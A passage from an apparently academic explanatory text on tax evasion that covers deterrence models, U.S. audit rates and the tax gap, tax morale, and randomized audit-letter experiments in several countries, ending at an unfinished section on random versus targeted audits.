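Almost forty years after the original paper, Sandmo called its view of the taxpayer's decision very narrow. In the model, the taxpayer chooses how much to hide, but his job, working hours and savings are fixed. The model also assumes that discovery always leads to conviction. In reality, a court may reject the authority's estimate of the hidden income, so the taxpayer cannot be sure of the penalty even if he knows the law.

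The objection Sandmo took most seriously was that the model predicts too many evaders. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding some income pays whenever the detection probability is below 50%. He put realistic audit rates well below 10%, so almost everyone should be cheating. He replied that taxpayers may greatly overestimate the detection probability, and that it is close to 1 for wages that employers report to the tax authority. He concluded that the model, if interpreted flexibly, does not have to predict an unrealistic number of evaders.

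He was less comfortable with the model's calculating, cynical taxpayers, and he doubted that exaggerated fear alone kept most people honest. In a later version he therefore added a guilty conscience. A taxpayer in that version hides income only if the tax saved on the first unit hidden is greater than the expected penalty and the guilt combined. This changes how many people evade, but those who do still respond to audits and penalties in the same direction as before. The model is therefore more reliable on how evaders react than on how many there are.

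At a detection probability of 1% and a penalty of 75%, hiding one unit of income saves the plumber 0.30 in tax and costs him about 0.005 on average in back tax and penalties. If he knows the true odds and reports the income anyway, something other than the audit, such as his conscience, must outweigh the average gain of about 0.295.

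## Why do most people pay when audits are rare?

Americans pay about 85% of their federal taxes voluntarily and on time, although the IRS audits only about one individual return in 300. The table gives audit rates from the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026) for 2021 returns, the most recent for which the usual three-year limit on audits has passed.

| Income on the return | Audit rate |
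|---|---|
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.5% |
| $25,000 to $500,000 | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.3% |

The IRS audits the poorest group at a higher rate than the middle group, partly because it closely checks claims for a tax credit for low-paid workers. Returns with this credit made up 20% of returns filed but 45% of completed audits. The rates already include audits that began years after the taxpayer filed.

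If the chance of detection really were 0.3%, someone who evaded $1,000 of tax would pay back only about $5 on average, even with the 75% penalty for fraud.

The IRS calls the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time the tax gap. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* gives the latest estimate, $696 billion for 2022. People who understated their tax account for $539 billion of this, and people who filed no return account for $63 billion. The other $94 billion is tax that people declared but did not pay on time. The IRS expects to eventually collect about $90 billion of the total.

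Some of the understated tax comes from mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the government $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* reports that the head of the IRS objects to this definition of fraud as too broad. Even the upper figure is far below what the basic model predicts. Alm (1996), in *Explaining Tax Compliance*, thinks this kind of gap should lead economists to ask why people cheat so little, rather than why they cheat so much.

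### Fewer auditors

The IRS has recently lost much of its capacity to audit. It had 27,217 audit and collection employees at the end of fiscal year 2024, after Congress gave it extra money. By January 2026 it had 17,517, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*, which summarises a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The extra money for enforcement ran out in December 2025.

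Revenue from IRS audits fell from $10 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The inspector general says the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals, but the counts in Taxgirl (2026) fell from about 387,000 to 307,000, or 21%. Audits of partnerships fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to KMUW's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026).

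Some figures rose, however. The IRS started 17% more audits of large corporations in fiscal 2025. Treasury officials also told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid bills rather than from audits, so it can rise while audits decline.

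### Income that the IRS can already see

The average audit rate is a poor measure of the risk of hiding wages. Under a system called third-party reporting, American employers send the IRS a form stating what each worker earned, and banks do the same for interest. The IRS received about 4.5 billion such documents in fiscal 2025, and its computers compare them with tax returns. If a nurse earned $60,000 and declares $50,000, the computers can flag the difference without an audit.

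The official audit rate doesn't include these checks. In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 cases that came from document matching, about twice its 497,621 audits, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. The agency does not pursue every mismatch. Deterrence depends on the chance that the IRS would discover a wage someone left out. The number of cases is a poor measure of that chance, because few people leave out a wage that they know the IRS can see.

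Withholding makes cheating even harder. The nurse's employer takes the tax out of her pay and sends it to the IRS, so she gains nothing from understating her wages unless the IRS pays her a refund. About two-thirds of the individual income tax the IRS collected in fiscal 2025 came from withholding. Withheld tax counts as voluntary payment in the official compliance rate, although most employees have little choice about it.

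An employer could agree with a worker to pay in cash and report nothing. But wages reduce a firm's taxable profit, so a firm that hides them loses a deduction unless it also hides some of its sales. In a large firm, many employees would also have to keep the secret.

Within the same tax system, with the same penalties, how much people misreport depends heavily on what the IRS can see. Johnson reports that taxpayers declare wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as rents and the earnings of some farms and small businesses, the IRS estimates that about 55% goes unreported on balance.

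Visibility may not cause the whole difference. People who want to cheat may choose to work for themselves, and a shopkeeper has more opportunity than an employee to make an honest mistake. A Danish experiment with random audits, described in the next section, found a similar contrast between kinds of income.

A laboratory experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the self-employed are simply less honest. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016) had students, employees and self-employed taxpayers earn money by working and then decide how much of it to declare. The self-employed, who are used to filing their own returns, complied most. If that carries over to real returns, the self-employed hide more income because they have more opportunity to. It may not carry over, since participants know the experimenters are watching and the stakes are small.

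Visibility therefore explains why people declare wages, which make up most income, but not why they declare nearly half of the income the IRS can't easily see. At an audit rate of 0.2%, the plumber in the model would hide all of his income. He would hide 55% only if the detection probability were about 47%.

The real probability of an audit must be well above 0.2% for a small business, at least if it hides a lot of income. An owner who declares no income but pays rent on a shop looks suspicious, and the IRS aims many of its audits at suspicious returns. This gives the owner a reason to declare a plausible amount and hide the rest. But the IRS has far too few auditors to bring the probability near 47%.

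### Fear that exceeds the risk

Taxpayers act on their own estimate of the chance of an audit, which may be much higher than the real chance. In a 1998 research review, the economists Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein concluded that people are generally poor at predicting their chance of an audit. Several of the studies they reviewed found that people overestimate it.

People would have to overestimate the risk of an audit enormously for that alone to explain why they pay. The plumber declares no income unless he believes the probability of detection is at least 39%, which is 130 times an audit rate of 0.3%.

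People can also know the right probability and still give it too much weight. Alm cites purchases of lottery tickets and earthquake insurance as evidence that many people do this with small chances. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of the effect in 1992 from people's choices between gambles. Under their formula for losses, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and a 0.3% chance as if it were about 2%. Even with that much overweighting, the plumber would still hide everything.

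Extreme risk aversion also fails to explain why most people pay. At a detection probability of 0.3%, the plumber would need a relative risk aversion of about 16, instead of 1, to declare half of his income, and about 82 to declare nine-tenths. Someone with a risk aversion of 82 would refuse a coin toss that might cost him 1% of his income, however much he could win.

Combining these effects makes the explanation more plausible. Suppose the plumber thinks his chance of being audited is 3%, ten times the actual rate, and Tversky and Kahneman's formula turns this into about 8%. A risk aversion of about 7 would then lead him to hide 55% of his income. Most economists would still consider that high, but not absurd. Fear might therefore explain much of the reporting of income that the IRS cannot see, provided that people both exaggerate the risk of an audit and are very risk-averse.

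The experimental evidence on fear of audits is mixed. Alm, McClelland and Schulze (1992), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes*, found signs that some participants, but not all, gave a low audit probability too much weight. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, higher fines increased compliance, but neither the audit probability nor information about it had any effect. That result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people weigh the chance of an audit, even if they exaggerate it.

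Taxpayers' high survey estimates of the risk of being caught may also be a result of their honesty rather than the reason for it. In 1995 the political scientists Scholz and Pinney reported that taxpayers' fear of being caught was more closely related to their sense of duty than to their actual risk. A dutiful person's disapproval of cheating may lead him to say that cheats usually get caught.

### Duty, public services and habit

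Researchers often use the term tax morale for the reasons people would still pay tax if nobody could be punished for evading it. Alm suspects that social norms, people's shared views of what is acceptable, may matter more than anything else. He cites surveys in which people who comply tend to regard evasion as immoral, and people whose friends evade tax are more likely to evade it themselves.

Alm acknowledges that such answers do not show what causes what. Someone who complains that the tax system is unfair may be excusing their own cheating. People may also choose friends who share their attitudes, or learn from their friends how to avoid getting caught.

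Alm's other argument is that countries with roughly the same taxes have very different levels of compliance, and he can think of no explanation except norms. Another possible explanation is that countries have different mixes of employers. A tax authority can see less of what people earn in a country with more small businesses and fewer large employers, even if the tax laws are identical.

In laboratory tax experiments, participants earn money, choose how much of it to declare and pay tax on that amount. The experimenters set the chance of an audit and can make it zero. Participants then have no small chance of an audit to overweight, so anyone who cares only about money should declare nothing. Some participants in experiments by Alm and colleagues still paid tax when there was no chance of an audit.

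People do not seem to pay simply because they disapprove of evasion. Alm and colleagues described the task to some participants in tax terms and to others in neutral terms, and the wording made no difference to their behaviour. If people declared income because they thought evasion was wrong, words such as "tax" should have reminded them of that and led them to declare more.

Alm and colleagues found evidence that people pay because they value what the taxes finance. In such experiments, tax payments often go into a common fund, which the experimenters increase and share out among the group. If five people share a fund that doubles, each gets back 40 cents for every dollar he pays in. An American taxpayer shares the benefits with more than 340 million people, so he gets back practically nothing from his own dollar. If he pays for the sake of public services, he must care about other people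 or feel that he owes something in return for what they pay.

Habit is harder to study, because a person who declares his full income out of habit looks the same as one who decides to do so every year. Paid preparers may also make people more likely to comply, because a client who wants to hide income has to deceive the preparer or find one willing to help. Preparers submitted 86.7 million of the 162.8 million individual returns the IRS processed in fiscal 2025.

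### What the auditors miss

Estimates of compliance depend on audits, which miss some evasion. Kasper and Alm note that the tax authority therefore usually doesn't know how much a taxpayer owes, even after an audit. The IRS adds an allowance for income its auditors overlook, but the allowance is uncertain for the kinds of evasion they almost never find.

Random audits miss the most hidden income among the highest earners. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), Guyton and co-authors compared the results of random audits with other data, including information on people who later admitted to having offshore accounts. They found that ordinary random audits almost never uncovered income hidden in such accounts. The audits also missed much of the income hidden in pass-through businesses, which pay no income tax themselves because their owners are supposed to declare the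 profits.

An auditor who examines only the owner's return sees the profit the business reported, but not whether the business left something out. To find out, the auditor would also have to audit the business, and perhaps other businesses that own parts of it. The IRS audited only 0.1% of partnership returns for 2021.

Guyton and co-authors estimated that the top 1% by income fail to report more than 20% of their true income, compared with 7% for the poorer half of the population. About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1% come from sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect. The chance of detection can therefore be low even when the audit rate is high. If auditors examine 6.6% of the richest taxpayers and find one in ten of the offshore accounts those taxpayers hold, an offshore account has less than a 0.7% chance of being detected.

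Accounting Today's *What the tax gap tells us* lists further omissions from the official estimate, including international evasion and illegal activity, and suggests that the true tax gap may be closer to $1 trillion. Taxpayers would then pay about 80% of what they owe on time, instead of 85%. Most people would still pay most of their taxes, but the official figures would overstate compliance for the income that is hardest to detect.

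### Deterrence or tax morale?

The economist Joel Slemrod thinks deterrence explains much more than the low audit rate suggests. In *Cheating Ourselves* (2007), he argued that employees who leave out wages their employer has reported will almost certainly be flagged, and that people comply least where enforcement is weakest. If people paid mainly out of duty, they would probably report cash income as reliably as wages.

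Alm replies, in effect, that detection can't fully explain compliance, and knows of no serious scholar of the subject who thinks it does. *From the lab to the field* (2016), a review of tax experiments, accepts that withholding gives most employees no choice about paying, but similarly argues that compliance is too high to come from coercion alone, since most countries cannot audit many taxpayers.

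These positions disagree less than they seem to. Slemrod's argument is strongest for wages, where detection is likely enough that even someone with no conscience does better by being honest. Tax morale is most needed to explain why people declare income that no third party reports to the IRS. Even there, it explains at most the 45% that people declare, because some of them declare income out of fear and some evasion is never detected.

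Better evidence comes from cases where the tax authority begins to see more about the same taxpayers. In 2011 American card companies began reporting to the IRS how much small businesses received in card payments. Slemrod and colleagues found that affected businesses declared more receipts, as deterrence predicts. But they also claimed more expenses, which the card companies did not report, and this offset much of the gain. The owners' sense of duty presumably did not change in 2011, so the higher receipts suggest that they were responding to the risk of being caught. The higher expenses suggest that many were still trying to keep their tax bills down.

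Removing the threat of audits would test whether people pay for reasons other than fear. If they kept declaring income that nobody else reported, long after learning that there would be no audits, fear could not be the reason. Laboratory experiments can create this situation only for an hour or two and with small sums.

The cuts at the IRS come closer to such a test. Both sides would expect wage reporting to stay about 99% accurate as long as document matching continues. If people declare cash income because they fear audits, they should declare less once they notice that there are fewer auditors, but if they do so out of duty or habit, little should change, at least for some years.

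The published figures do not yet show whether people have paid a smaller share of the tax they owe since the audit cuts. Federal tax payments rose by 4.2% in fiscal 2025 while audits fell, but payments could have risen because people earned more, even if they hid a larger share of their income. The IRS projected the 85% compliance rate from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so it cannot show the effect of the cuts. An update for 2023 was due in autumn 2025, but the IRS has delayed it. That update would also be too early, because measuring the effect requires random audits of returns filed after the cuts.

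## What happens when tax authorities change the threat of audit?

The cuts at the IRS changed the threat of audit for all American taxpayers at once, so nobody can observe what they would have paid without the cuts. In a field experiment, the tax authority picks some taxpayers at random, sends them a letter announcing an audit or audits them, and compares their later returns with those of taxpayers it left alone. Because the selection is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the letter or the audit.

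### Minnesota's letters

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to tell them that it would closely examine their 1994 state and federal returns (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The department said it would contact them about any discrepancies and might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. By then recipients could no longer change their 1994 income, but their returns were not due until April, so they could still change what they declared.

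Coleman compared the change in the letter recipients' reported income and state tax since 1993 with the change in a group that got no letter. Among people with incomes up to $100,000, who make up 97% of taxpayers, the recipients reported $1,131 more income and paid $87 more tax. But the department had deliberately included extra people who had very low incomes or whom it considered likely to evade. After adjusting to match the real mix of taxpayers, the additional tax was $41, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of $24, so it could be due to chance. The balance people still owed when they filed is a more precise measure because changes in income affect it less. On that measure, the effect was $51, with a standard error of $18.

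People with more opportunity to hide income responded more. Recipients who had business or farm income, and who paid tax on it in instalments instead of through withholding, reported $2,004 more income and paid $186 more tax, an increase of almost 10%. The others paid $36 more, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*). The standard model predicts this difference, because an audit adds little to the risk of hiding a wage that the employer has already reported.

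Some recipients seem to have thought carefully about the penalties. Those in the subgroup with the strongest response paid an average of $736 more tax and sent in almost half of it before filing their returns, which can reduce the penalty for late payment. Coleman found this subgroup by using a computer to search through many ways of dividing the sample, and he warns that repeating the experiment would probably show a smaller effect.

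The department also sent letters without a threat to two groups of about 20,000 people. One letter explained what taxes pay for and had no clear effect. The other said that most people pay honestly, and Coleman credits it with a modest increase in tax. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod later analysed the same letters and concluded that neither had worked.

### Why might a certain audit backfire?

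Minnesotans with incomes above $100,000 responded differently from the others. Their average tax fell by $288 relative to the comparison group, but the standard error was $2,482 because a few people's incomes changed enormously. In a statistical test that ignores the size of such extreme changes, the letter did reduce reported income and tax. However, 21% of the high earners who got the letter declared additional items, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of those who got no letter.

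In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), Blumenthal and her co-authors suggest that high earners may treat an audit as a negotiation, with the tax return as their opening offer. A low offer leaves them room to concede more later. In a normal year, the risk that a low offer might trigger an audit is a reason to declare more, but someone who already expects an audit no longer has that reason.

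A model that Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) use in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* helps to make this precise. They let the detection probability p rise with the amount of income hidden, e. With a penalty of s times the evaded tax, a risk-neutral taxpayer gains by hiding one more unit as long as

p + e × p′ < 1/(1 + s),

where p′ is the increase in p from hiding that unit. The second term is there because hiding more also endangers the income he has already hidden.

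Suppose the plumber who earns 100 is risk-neutral and faces a penalty of 75%. If p rises by half a percentage point for each unit he hides, he hides about 57, at which point p is about 29%. If p were 29% no matter how much he hid, he would hide everything. A risk that grows with the amount hidden can lead him to report part of his income even when the risk is fairly low.

Now suppose he receives a letter promising a certain audit, and believes that auditors find hidden income half the time, regardless of the amount. His p has risen from 29% to 50%, but hiding more no longer increases it. Since 50% is below the 57% threshold, he now hides everything. The example is extreme, because auditors are more likely to notice a large missing sum than a small one. It would apply best to people with complicated finances, whose hidden income auditors often fail to find.

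### Half the returns, or all of them

Denmark's tax authority ran a much larger experiment with about 42,800 people. It first audited the 2006 returns of a random half thoroughly and without warning, and did not audit the other half, whatever their returns looked like. Kleven and colleagues report that people had hidden only 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others reported. For income that people reported themselves, the hidden amount was 37% of what they had declared. That figure is high partly because Kleven and colleagues subtract people's own deductions and losses from the declared amount, and it is about 16% without the subtraction.

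In 2008 the authority sent letters announcing audits to some of the employees in both halves. It told one group that it would audit all of them, and another that it would audit half. Danish employees receive a return filled in with what others have reported, and the letters arrived shortly after it, about a month before the deadline. Of the employees who got no letter, 13.4% changed something on the return.

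Compared with no letter, the 50% letter increased the share of people who changed their return in the authority's favour by 1.04 percentage points. The 100% letter increased it by another 0.95 points, so the threat of a certain audit had about twice the effect of an even chance of one, which fits the economic model well. Hardly anyone made additional changes in their own favour, so the letters did not simply lead people to check their returns more carefully.

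Only about one in fifty employees responded to the letter threatening a 100% chance of audit, though, and most employees have little income that nobody else reports. The self-employed, who have more of this income, received no letters. The amounts by which people changed their returns also varied too much to show an effect, so Kleven and colleagues measured how many people made changes. This measure counts a person who added 100 kroner the same as one who added 100,000.

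### Chilean firms and their suppliers

In 2008 Chile's tax authority tried to change only how likely firms thought an audit was. It sent letters telling about 102,000 randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms that it had selected them for analysis and might summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. This was true, but the authority routinely analysed all firms and had not planned any extra audits. Interviews with almost 100 business representatives before the mailing showed that the letter made an audit seem much more likely.

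In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) compared these firms with about 307,000 that received no letter. The recipients quickly paid more value added tax (VAT), and the share paying more than in the year before rose by a little over one percentage point. Other firms received a letter about the tax authority's website or one praising Chile's high tax compliance. Neither letter had a comparable effect, so firms were not just reacting to mail from the authority.

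The response also depended on who the customers were. VAT is a 19% tax on the difference between a firm's sales and its purchases. If a baker buys flour for 100 and sells the bread for 150, he owes 9.5. To deduct the flour he needs a receipt from the miller, and that receipt is also evidence of the miller's sale. The people who buy the bread can't deduct it, so they don't need a receipt for tax purposes.

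The threat of an audit had much less effect on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers. If firms had been hiding both equally, it should have had more effect on sales to other firms, because receipts make those sales easier to find in an audit. Pomeranz concludes that the receipts had already deterred firms from hiding most of these sales. This assumes that the two kinds of sale do not differ in some other way that affects the response. She compared them within the same firm, which rules out differences between firms, such as in their attitude to risk.

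Firms in Chile kept most of these receipts in handwritten books that the tax authority saw only during an audit. The receipts therefore deterred evasion only because an auditor might compare the books of two firms.

A second experiment tested whether threatening a firm with an audit changes how much tax its trading partners pay. Pomeranz studied 5,600 very small firms that the tax authority suspected of evasion and planned to audit. The authority warned a random half of them about six months before the audits began. It then used both groups' books to identify the firms they had traded with before the warning. The warned firms' suppliers started to pay more VAT than the other firms' suppliers, but there was no such difference between the two groups' business customers.

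If the baker hides both his flour purchase and his bread sale, he avoids 9.5 in tax, and the miller can avoid 19 by hiding the flour sale. If the threat of an audit makes the baker declare the bread sale, he owes 28.5 unless he can deduct the tax on the flour. He then wants a receipt from the miller, which would reduce his tax by 19, and the miller has to declare the sale. A business that buys the baker's bread has no similar reason to pay more tax, because a new receipt from him increases its deduction.

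The authority managed to audit only 1,527 of the 5,600 firms, so the data don't include the trading partners of the rest. Pomeranz found that warned and unwarned firms listed similar numbers and kinds of partners, which makes it less likely that the warned firms had altered their books.

### Does the number matter, or only the mention of an audit?

The Minnesota and Chilean letters didn't state the probability of an audit, so they show only that a threat can work. The theory also predicts that people who think an audit is more likely will declare more. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues tested this prediction in Uruguay (*Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, 2023).

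Researchers and the country's tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters gave figures for how often the authority had audited similar firms in recent years and how large the penalties had been. The researchers calculated these figures for each firm from a new random sample of similar firms, so two almost identical firms could receive different figures, both based on real data. The average audit rate in the letters was about 12% over three years, and the average penalty was about 30% of the evaded tax.

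Firms that received these figures paid about 6% more VAT than firms that received a plain letter. But those that happened to receive a high audit figure paid no more than those that received a low one. In a separate group, the authority told some firms that their chance of an audit in the following year was 25% and others that it was 50%. Again, the higher number made no detectable difference.

The second result is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because the basic model also predicts no difference between the two letters. With a penalty of 30%, the deterrence threshold is 1/1.3, or 77%, so a risk-neutral firm would hide everything at an audit probability of either 25% or 50%. So would the cautious plumber with logarithmic utility. But the basic model cannot explain why a letter mentioning a probability of 12% made firms pay more at all. Versions of the model that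 explain why firms hide only part of their income have the opposite difficulty. They predict that the stated probability should matter, because firms weigh a little more evasion against a little more risk.

Bergolo and colleagues also asked firms how likely they thought an audit was. Firms that had not seen the figures greatly overestimated the chance, so a firm that weighed the odds would have evaded more after learning the true figure. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that mentioning audits frightens firms into compliance and that firms pay little attention to the odds.

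The Danish and Uruguayan results can be reconciled if people distinguish between no threat, a possible audit and a certain one, but not between 25% and 50%. Danish employees responded more to 100% than to 50%, but a 100% probability means the audit is certain. The difference between the 50% letter and no letter could come from the mention of audits alone. The results may also differ because Danish employees and Uruguayan firms have different opportunities to evade. Neither experiment shows that people respond to the size of a probability below 100%, where nearly all real audit rates fall.

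### The years after an audit

An audit is more vivid than a letter and gives the taxpayer better information. In the year after the Danish audits, reported income grew by an average of 2,554 kroner (about $490) more among people in the audited half than among the others. Almost all of this difference, 2,322 kroner, was in income that people reported themselves. The extra income was 45% of the unreported income the audits had found, and the extra tax was 55% of the unpaid tax.

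These figures exclude the money that auditors recovered directly, because they come from new returns that nobody had yet corrected. They are also averages that include many people who never knew they had been audited, because the Danish authority contacted people only when it suspected an error. Most people who learned of an audit therefore also learned that the auditors had found something.

Kleven and colleagues interpret the increase as deterrence, because people now think they are more likely to be caught. But an honest person who had misunderstood a rule would also report more after being corrected. They also cite as evidence that the later letters had less effect on people who had already been audited, as one would expect if those people were already worried. This is true of all changes to the return taken together, but for changes in the authority's favour the effect was nearly the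 same in both groups, at 1.49 percentage points among audited people and 1.54 among the others.

British data suggest a third explanation. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw studied more than 53,000 random audits of people who file their own returns. People reported more tax for at least five years after an audit, and the extra tax came to about 1.5 times the underpayment the audit had found. Only people with errors in their returns responded, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income than for irregular ones.

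The lack of response among people with correct returns is weak evidence against the idea that audits work mainly by making people think audits are common, because these people had no hidden income to add. Differences in how fast the effect fades for each kind of income are more informative, since a general fear of audits should fade at about the same speed for all of them. Advani, Elming and Shaw think that audits work by giving the authority information. Once it knows that someone receives a pension or rent from a flat, it will notice if that income disappears from the next return. Profits from a trade vary from year to year, so a past audit is a weaker guide to what they should be now. In this account, people still respond to the risk of being caught, but an audit mostly increases the real risk for the income it uncovered, rather than just correcting a mistaken belief.

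*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker and colleagues, 2018) also found a lasting effect in the United States, where people the IRS had audited at random reported more income in later years. Random selection matters because someone audited over a suspicious return might have reported more the next year even without the audit.

### Audits that find nothing

An audit can also reassure an evader, because she learns how much auditors miss as well as how common audits are. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks she has a 20% chance of being audited and that an auditor would have a 90% chance of finding her unrecorded sales, which makes p 18%. If an auditor comes and finds nothing, she may raise the first estimate to 30% but cut the second to 40%, which lowers her estimate of p to 12%.

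Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income that audits uncovered. Participants complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones. Those who had been relatively honest before the audit responded most strongly. Because the experimenters decided how much the audits uncovered, differences in participants' skill at hiding money cannot explain the result.

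Real audits seem to have similar effects. Beer, Kasper and colleagues studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (2020). They estimate that people who had to pay more tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the following year than they would have otherwise, while people whose audits ended without additional tax reported about 15% less. The IRS did not choose whom to audit at random, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers matched audited people with similar people who were not audited. The decrease among people who owed no additional tax isn't necessarily evasion, since an honest taxpayer may have learned from the audit that the IRS accepts a deduction she had been too cautious to claim.

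*Detection Without Deterrence* (Best, Shah and Waseem, 2021) studied a national programme of random VAT audits in Pakistan. The auditors found a lot of evasion, but the audited firms did not report more tax in later years, so an audit that detects evasion does not necessarily deter it.

Laboratory participants often declare less income immediately after an audit, even when they were caught underreporting. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell would not land in the same place. Some participants probably believe that an audit is less likely soon after the last one, although each audit is drawn independently. Others may want to win back what they lost.

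In Denmark, by contrast, average reported income rose in the first year after an audit. The results may differ partly because experimenters often announce the audit rate, so an audit teaches participants nothing new about it. A Danish taxpayer could learn a lot from a first audit.

Outside the laboratory, expecting a quiet period after an audit can also be sensible. DeBacker and colleagues found in a 2015 study that American corporations became gradually more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years after an audit, and then sharply less so. A company would behave this way if it expected the IRS to return only after several years. Its belief about the current year's risk could then be correct, even though it differs from the average audit rate.

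### How much revenue does deterrence add?

If audited people pay more tax for years, the money an audit brings in immediately is only part of its return. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimated both the immediate and the later revenue for the United States. For returns from 2010 to 2014, each dollar the IRS spent on audits brought in $2.17 immediately. For the richest 0.1% of taxpayers, it brought in $6.30, because their audits uncovered enough extra tax to outweigh their higher cost.

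They then used random audits to measure the extra tax people paid in the years after an audit, and found that it came to at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. With that extra tax included, each additional dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners raised more than $12, compared with about $5 for people with below-average incomes.

Differences in what each study counts explain part of the gap between the American estimate and the European ones. The Danish figure of 55% covers only the first year. If the effect had stayed the same for three years, the total would have been about 1.65 times the tax found, close to the British figure. The American estimate is still about twice as large.

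Boning, Hendren and colleagues call the later payments deterrence, but their method does not separate the effect of fear from the effects of people knowing the rules better or the IRS having more information. The distinction may not matter to a government deciding how many auditors to hire, since the revenue is the same whatever the cause. It does matter for predicting what would happen if audits became rarer, because people who have learned the rules may keep following them, while people who pay out of fear may stop once the fear fades.

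Their estimate also leaves out taxpayers who pay more because the IRS audits other people. Experiments so far have measured only small parts of this effect, such as the one among the Chilean suppliers. *Heard It through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and co-authors, 2020) studied another part. The IRS sent letters to some firms at risk of not paying over the tax they had withheld from wages, and visited others. The visited firms paid much more, and other clients of their tax preparers paid slightly more. The letters had a much smaller effect on the firms that received them, and none on other clients of those firms' preparers.

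### What people come to believe

Most of these studies do not ask taxpayers how likely they think an audit is. When taxpayers pay more after a letter or an audit, the researchers infer that they now think an audit is more likely. This inference can be wrong, because the Uruguayan firms paid more even after they were given an honest figure for the audit probability, which should have lowered their estimates. The experiments therefore show that many people anticipate audits, but provide much less evidence that they use probabilities to do so.

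It is also unclear how long the threat in a letter remains effective. Minnesota's letter concerned a single year's return. The Chilean authority sent a second batch of letters five months after the first, to different firms, and those firms also responded strongly. Pomeranz takes this to suggest that such letters do not lose their effect very quickly, but warns that repeated threats without additional audits could damage the authority's credibility.

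The threats were also far larger than the changes that tax authorities usually make. Minnesota promised to examine every recipient's return, Denmark announced audit rates of 50% and 100%, and the lower of the two audit rates that Uruguay threatened was 25%. If the IRS doubled its audit rate, it would rise only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and taxpayers would not get personal letters about the change.

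## Should audits be random or aimed at suspicious returns?

A tax authority has to choose whose returns to examine, as well as how many audits to carry out or threaten. With a fixed number of auditors, it can raise the risk of an audit for some people only by lowering it for others.

Suppose 100,000 people file returns, 10,000 of them hide income, and the tax authority can carry out 1,000 audits. If it picks returns at random, it finds about 100 evaders. Suppose instead that a scoring formula flags 5,000 returns, 3,000 of them from evaders. If the authority audits 1,000 of the flagged returns, it finds about 600 evaders, but the 7,000 evaders whom the formula missed run no risk of an audit. The flagged evaders also have a reason to find out what the formula looks for, and those who succeed can avoid being flagged next year.

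Concentrating audits can also deter more people than spreading them out. In the model, with a 75% penalty, people pay in full only if their chance of being audited is above 57%. A thousand random audits, which give everyone a 1% chance, therefore deter nobody. If the authority announced that it would spend all 1,000 audits on a group of 1,700 people, such as the roofers in one city, that group would pay in full. Everyone else could cheat without being audited, so the way the authority chooses the group matters a lot.

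### Checking only the bad news

Some of the theory of when to check a report comes from work on loans and insurance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers someone with an uncertain income that only they can see directly, though others can verify it at a cost.

If a firm's loan repayment depended on the profit it reported, and the lender never checked, the firm would always report whatever profit led to the smallest payment. The lender therefore has to ask for the same fixed sum whenever it does not check, and it checks only when the firm reports too little profit to pay that sum. An ordinary loan works this way, with bankruptcy serving as the audit. An insurance policy with a deductible works in a similar way, since the insurer investigates only when a customer claims a large enough loss.

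Under this rule, the lender checks every report of a bad year. Townsend then shows that checking only some of them can be better. If the lender checks them all and takes everything from a firm that lied, a firm that had a good year is far better off paying what it owes. The lender can therefore save money by checking less often, as long as lying doesn't become profitable. Townsend considered this a major criticism of the fixed rule he uses in the rest of his paper. He also notes that if losing everything is terrible enough, the chance of a check can fall almost to zero, as Becker concluded.

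In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png applied the same idea to taxes. They found that in very general circumstances the authority should audit some reports at random and reward people whose audits show they told the truth. A reward makes honesty more valuable, so it can partly replace a larger fine.

Kim Border and Joel Sobel, then at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), also found that honest taxpayers should get a rebate after an audit. Border did not expect such a rebate to become law. He said in *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, that it might be unfair to choose at random which honest people get paid.

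### Why audit people who are telling the truth?

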